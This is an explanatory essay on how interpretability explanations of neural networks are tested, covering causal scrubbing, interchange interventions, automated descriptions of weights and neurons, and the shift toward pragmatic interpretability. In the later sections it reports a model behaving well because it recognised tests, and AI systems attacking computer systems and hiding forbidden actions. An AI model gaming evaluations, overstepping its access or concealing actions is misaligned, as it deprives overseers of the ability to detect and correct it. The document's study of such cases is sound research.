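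These circuits contain what the model needs. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the missing weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the circuit's weights recovered 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the correct class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%. But a circuit with 15% of DeiT-III's 74,160 nodes has about 11,000 nodes, so it can pass a demanding causal test and still be far too big for anyone to read.

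Zhang also measured how specifically single neurons and sparse-autoencoder features responded to each class. Changes in circuit size had no clear relation to changes in these scores or in the quality of attribution maps, which highlight the pixels behind a decision. A standard way to test such a map is to delete the highlighted pixels first and measure how quickly the model loses confidence. The pruned models lost confidence sooner, which would normally mean better maps. But they also lost it sooner when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, so the better score came from the models being more fragile.

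These results show that a model can become simpler by one measure and not by another, so anyone who calls a circuit "simpler" needs to specify the measure. They do not show how well size predicts human understanding, because nobody read the circuits.

### Swapping values that should be equivalent

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the explanation of a circuit rather than counting its components. The researcher writes the explanation as a formal hypothesis that specifies which differences between inputs matter for each component. If the hypothesis is correct, a component's values should be interchangeable across inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

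Suppose a network reads two digits, x and y, and answers whether their sum is even or odd. Component P reads x and component Q reads y. A researcher proposes that P records only whether x is odd, that Q does the same for y, and that the network answers "even" when the two agree. One swap works like this:

1. Run the network on x = 3 and y = 5. It answers "even".
2. Find another input where x is odd, such as x = 7 and y = 2, and record P's value there.
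3. Run the first input again with that value in place of P's own.
4. Check whether the answer is still "even", as the hypothesis predicts.

A wrong hypothesis can fail this test. If the researcher had proposed that P records whether x is greater than 4, then 3 and 2 would count as equivalent. But giving P its value for 2 would change the answer to "odd", since 2 + 5 = 7.

The full procedure makes many such swaps at once throughout the network, over many inputs. It also gives each component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant a value from a random input. The result can be scored like normalised faithfulness, with guessing as the baseline. If the network is right 98% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the scrubbed network is right 86% of the time, the hypothesis scores 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

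Causal scrubbing can detect errors that an ordinary faithfulness score misses. In the network that outputs A OR B, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. As a hypothesis, {A} treats B as irrelevant, so scrubbing gives B its value from a random input. When X is 0, B will sometimes be 1 and the network will wrongly output 1, so the test rejects {A}. But if the researcher used only inputs where X is 1, B would never change and {A} would pass.

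A hypothesis can also pass without fully describing a component. P might store the digit itself, and the network might add the digits before checking whether the sum is even. Swapping 3 for 7 would still give the right answer, because 7 + 5 is also even. The researcher would have correctly identified what matters about P for this task, but would be wrong to conclude that P stores nothing else.

Vague hypotheses pass too easily. If a hypothesis treats every value of x as different, the only permitted swaps replace P's value with the same value, so the network cannot fail the test. This is similar to the trivial interpretation, in which a circuit is its own explanation. A high score means little unless the hypothesis rules out a lot. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they can in faithfulness scores.

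A nearly correct explanation can also score poorly on this test. Swapping many values at once can produce combinations that never occur in the normal network, and a low overall score does not show which part of the hypothesis was wrong. Researchers can make fewer swaps at a time to find the mistake, but then they test less of the explanation at once.

### Checking a network against an algorithm

In the example above, the swap should leave the answer unchanged. Mueller and colleagues tested for carrying in addition with a method called an interchange intervention. This method usually makes a swap that should change the network's answer in the same way as it changes the answer of a proposed algorithm.

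For the digits 3 and 5, the algorithm's variables are "x is odd" and "y is odd", and its answer is "even". Replacing the first variable with its value for x = 4 changes the algorithm's answer to "odd". If P carries that variable, setting P to its value for x = 4 should make the network answer "odd" too. The score is the percentage of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

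The choice of swaps affects how informative the score is. Suppose nine in ten swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. A network would score 90% even if P had no effect on its output. A fair test needs to include enough swaps that change the algorithm's answer.

Even a perfect score may not identify the algorithm. An algorithm that adds the digits and then checks whether the sum is even predicts the same answer as the odd-or-even algorithm for every swap at P or Q. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to test another part of the network, such as a component that might store the sum.

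The researcher also has to map each variable to a place in the network. A flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit, so a simple map chosen on some inputs and tested on others gives better evidence.

Someone who writes a hypothesis that passes either test has probably understood something about the network. Other people may still be unable to follow the hypothesis, particularly if it needs hundreds of variables. Both tests also check the formal version, and the short description that readers remember may leave out some of its conditions.

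### Descriptions of single weights

Checking a large model by hand would take too long, so researchers increasingly have language models write and test the descriptions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for single weights. They asked when each weight matters across all of a model's usual text, instead of choosing a task first.

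The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model read the words around those places and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters. One function returned "true" whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

They then tested a function f with two measurements based on the model's loss:

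recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L(0)) / (L(∅) − L(0))

inverse = 1 − (L(not f) − L(0)) / (L(∅) − L(0))

L(0) is the normal loss and L(∅) is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L(f) is the loss with the weight active only where f is true, and L(not f) is the loss with it active only where f is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where f is true brings the loss down to 2.001, and restoring it only where f is false brings it down to 2.009. Recovery is then 0.9 and inverse is 0.1. (These numbers are also invented.)

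The function's score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight needed a score of at least 0.75 to count as interpretable. The function also had to be false for at least half of all tokens, because a function that is always true would get a perfect score while explaining nothing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose the best function for each weight using one sample of text, then retested it on other samples. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average over ten new samples was reliably high enough.

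| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About one weight in eight in Pythia-70M seemed interpretable on the original text, but testing on new text showed that almost none of those results were reliable. The sparse models kept a clear advantage, and this evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruning a circuit for a chosen task. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao's model failed the strictest test.

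Some of those weights may have a clear purpose that the functions could not express, because the functions mostly checked one token or its immediate neighbours. They could not easily express a condition such as "inside an open string", which matters for code, or recognise whether a phrase refers to a person. Many weights also have so little effect on the loss that it is hard to measure where they matter. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with larger effects passed the strictest test.

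Describing individual weights sometimes revealed more than labeling the whole neuron would. One neuron in Gao's model seemed to detect numbers. Each of its nine nonzero input weights got its own description, with separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. The label "detects digits" would leave out this division. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that each description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

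### Descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger language model. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The researchers then gave the description to another language model, the judge, and set it three tasks:

- In detection, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
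- In simulation, it predicted the neuron's activity token by token. When the neuron was strongly active, these predictions recovered 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- In input synthesis, it wrote text intended to activate the neuron. This text produced stronger activity than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is probably the easiest of these tasks. If a neuron fired only for Colorado but its description mentioned only "American states", the judge would still do well as long as few of the random passages mentioned other states. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the mistake.

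Simulation is stricter because the judge has to predict both where the neuron fires and how strongly. It also ties the description to the model's performance. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible repair recovered 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.006. The score covers strong activity, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect and are easiest to describe.

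Input synthesis tests whether the description identifies something that activates the neuron by having a judge use it to create new examples. Because the examples are new, success is harder to explain as a coincidence in the original ones. But a description could succeed while omitting the neuron's second role, since text that uses the first role would be enough to activate it.

None of the three scores directly measures whether someone understands a circuit. A neuron's description may predict when it fires without explaining how later neurons use its output. Tigges and colleagues study those connections separately by tracing what drives each neuron and what it affects. A reader would still have to combine many such descriptions to explain the model's answer.

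### When the reader is a language model

A judge model costs little to run, so researchers can test thousands of descriptions in the same way. Using one also separates a description's writer from its reader, which helps expose vague wording. If a capable judge cannot use a description to predict new cases, a person probably cannot either.

Success is harder to interpret, because a language model can process hundreds of descriptions at once and draw on facts that few people know. Whether a weight counts as interpretable can also depend on which model tries to describe it. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated their experiment with four language models writing the functions, the percentage of interpretable weights varied by up to about 30 points. Stronger models tended to find more interpretable weights, but the sparse networks were more interpretable with all four.

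Training a system to produce descriptions for another model could widen the gap between useful descriptions and understandable ones. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn an internal vector into text and the other to rebuild the vector from that text. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward text that was interpretable or faithful.

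The descriptions read as plausible explanations and became more informative during training, although the two copies could in principle settle on wording that carries information in a way people would not notice. Some descriptions revealed what the model had inferred about a user's gender or occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies with other methods, which was necessary because readable text may still be wrong. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of a vector produced a given description, and that the system may invent thoughts the model never had.

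These systems produce the kind of explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, one that sounds convincing whether or not it is true. Testing the explanations against new inputs and interventions reduces the risk of accepting a false one, but only a study with people can measure whether readers would draw the right conclusions from the text.

### Tests with human readers

Crowdworkers' ratings, such as those in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure only how plausible an explanation seems. The paper's experiment with a profession classifier was a better test, because the classifier would probably not have improved so much if the person who chose which features to remove had often misunderstood them. But that person only had to judge what each feature was about, not how the features worked together.

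To predict the full model's failure on long lists, Gao and colleagues had to understand how parts of the bracket-counting circuit combined. But they had found the circuit themselves, so their success does not show that a newcomer could learn the same thing from a diagram.

A more direct study could give newcomers a circuit with its descriptions and ask them to predict what the network would do. The questions would have to require more than ordinary knowledge. Readers can guess that "Mary" should complete a gift sentence without studying the circuit, but it is harder to predict the effect of disabling all three Name Movers. A reader who knew only about those heads would wrongly expect the model to fail.

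Comparison groups would show where any improvement came from. One group could see no circuit, and another could see the right circuit with its descriptions shuffled between components. If the second group did as well as readers with the correct descriptions, the descriptions would not be causing the improvement. Researchers could also give people circuits of different sizes but similar faithfulness. That would directly measure how much harder a circuit becomes to understand as it grows, and show whether its size is best counted in nodes, edges or weights.

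The result would still depend on who the readers were and how much time they had, so researchers would need to report both, just as they report the prompts and ablation used to compute a faithfulness score.

### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers have moved towards judging interpretability by whether it helps with a practical problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure progress with "proxy tasks". These tasks are concrete, have objective results, and are chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

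One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal vectors for a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues came to doubt that this measure was very informative. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and they did not know how much error was acceptable or how much a small improvement helped them understand the model.

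Researchers learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders' features. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge also gave poor results, although the autoencoders remained useful for finding things that researchers had not expected. Improving a circuit's scores for faithfulness and size likewise does not show whether anyone can do more with the circuit.

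Their main example of useful work needed no circuit. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. In a talk about the new approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for simple methods, since steering the model in this way had worked better than more complicated techniques.

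Anthropic's priorities have since changed in a similar way. For years, its interpretability team mainly tried to break models into understandable components and explain how these worked together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that it also studies models at other levels of abstraction. On the team's page, Anthropic describes the same change as a move from mapping mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

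Lindsey argues that there is an urgent need for explanations of models that people can understand. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss misbehaviour. Claude models and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to those actions and explain it to the public. They often need an answer about one incident and may not be able to wait for a complete account of the model.

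Usefulness is easier to measure than understanding, and measuring it can show that an explanation has no practical value, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation is true. Subtracting a direction can change a model's behaviour in the desired way even if researchers have misunderstood what else the direction does. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system would also pass a test of usefulness.

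A practical test is more informative about a circuit if the result depends on getting the mechanism right. The classifier experiment met this condition to some extent, because the person had to identify the features that carried gender. A comparison with simpler methods is still necessary. If ordinary retraining on balanced data fixed the classifier equally well, the repair might be useful but give researchers little reason to look for circuits.

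### The case for seeking full mechanisms

Nanda and colleagues argue mainly about where additional effort would do the most good. They accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and they do not argue that it should stop. One commenter on their post doubted that researchers can choose well where to direct their effort, because important discoveries often come from curiosity and have no predictable use. The commenter suggested that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual effects. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers should usually prefer those if they might be enough.

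*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that judging research by its effect on a practical measure may favour methods that improve the measure over methods that explain the model. It also argues that interpretability has to compete with techniques that skip the work of looking inside the model. A project could improve understanding but lose to them, and then nobody would continue it long enough to find out what the understanding was useful for.

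The strength of this objection depends partly on whether researchers can work out full mechanisms. If Cammarata is right that a network's own neurons are already readable, the long-term project may take less time than the laboratories assumed when they changed course, though researchers would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

An accurate mechanism can also help people find a failure that nobody had thought to test for, if they understand the mechanism well enough to see what follows from it. A list of proxy tasks would tend to miss this use, because someone has to think of a problem before they can turn it into a task. Gao and colleagues thought of testing long lists because they understood how the model estimated nesting depth.
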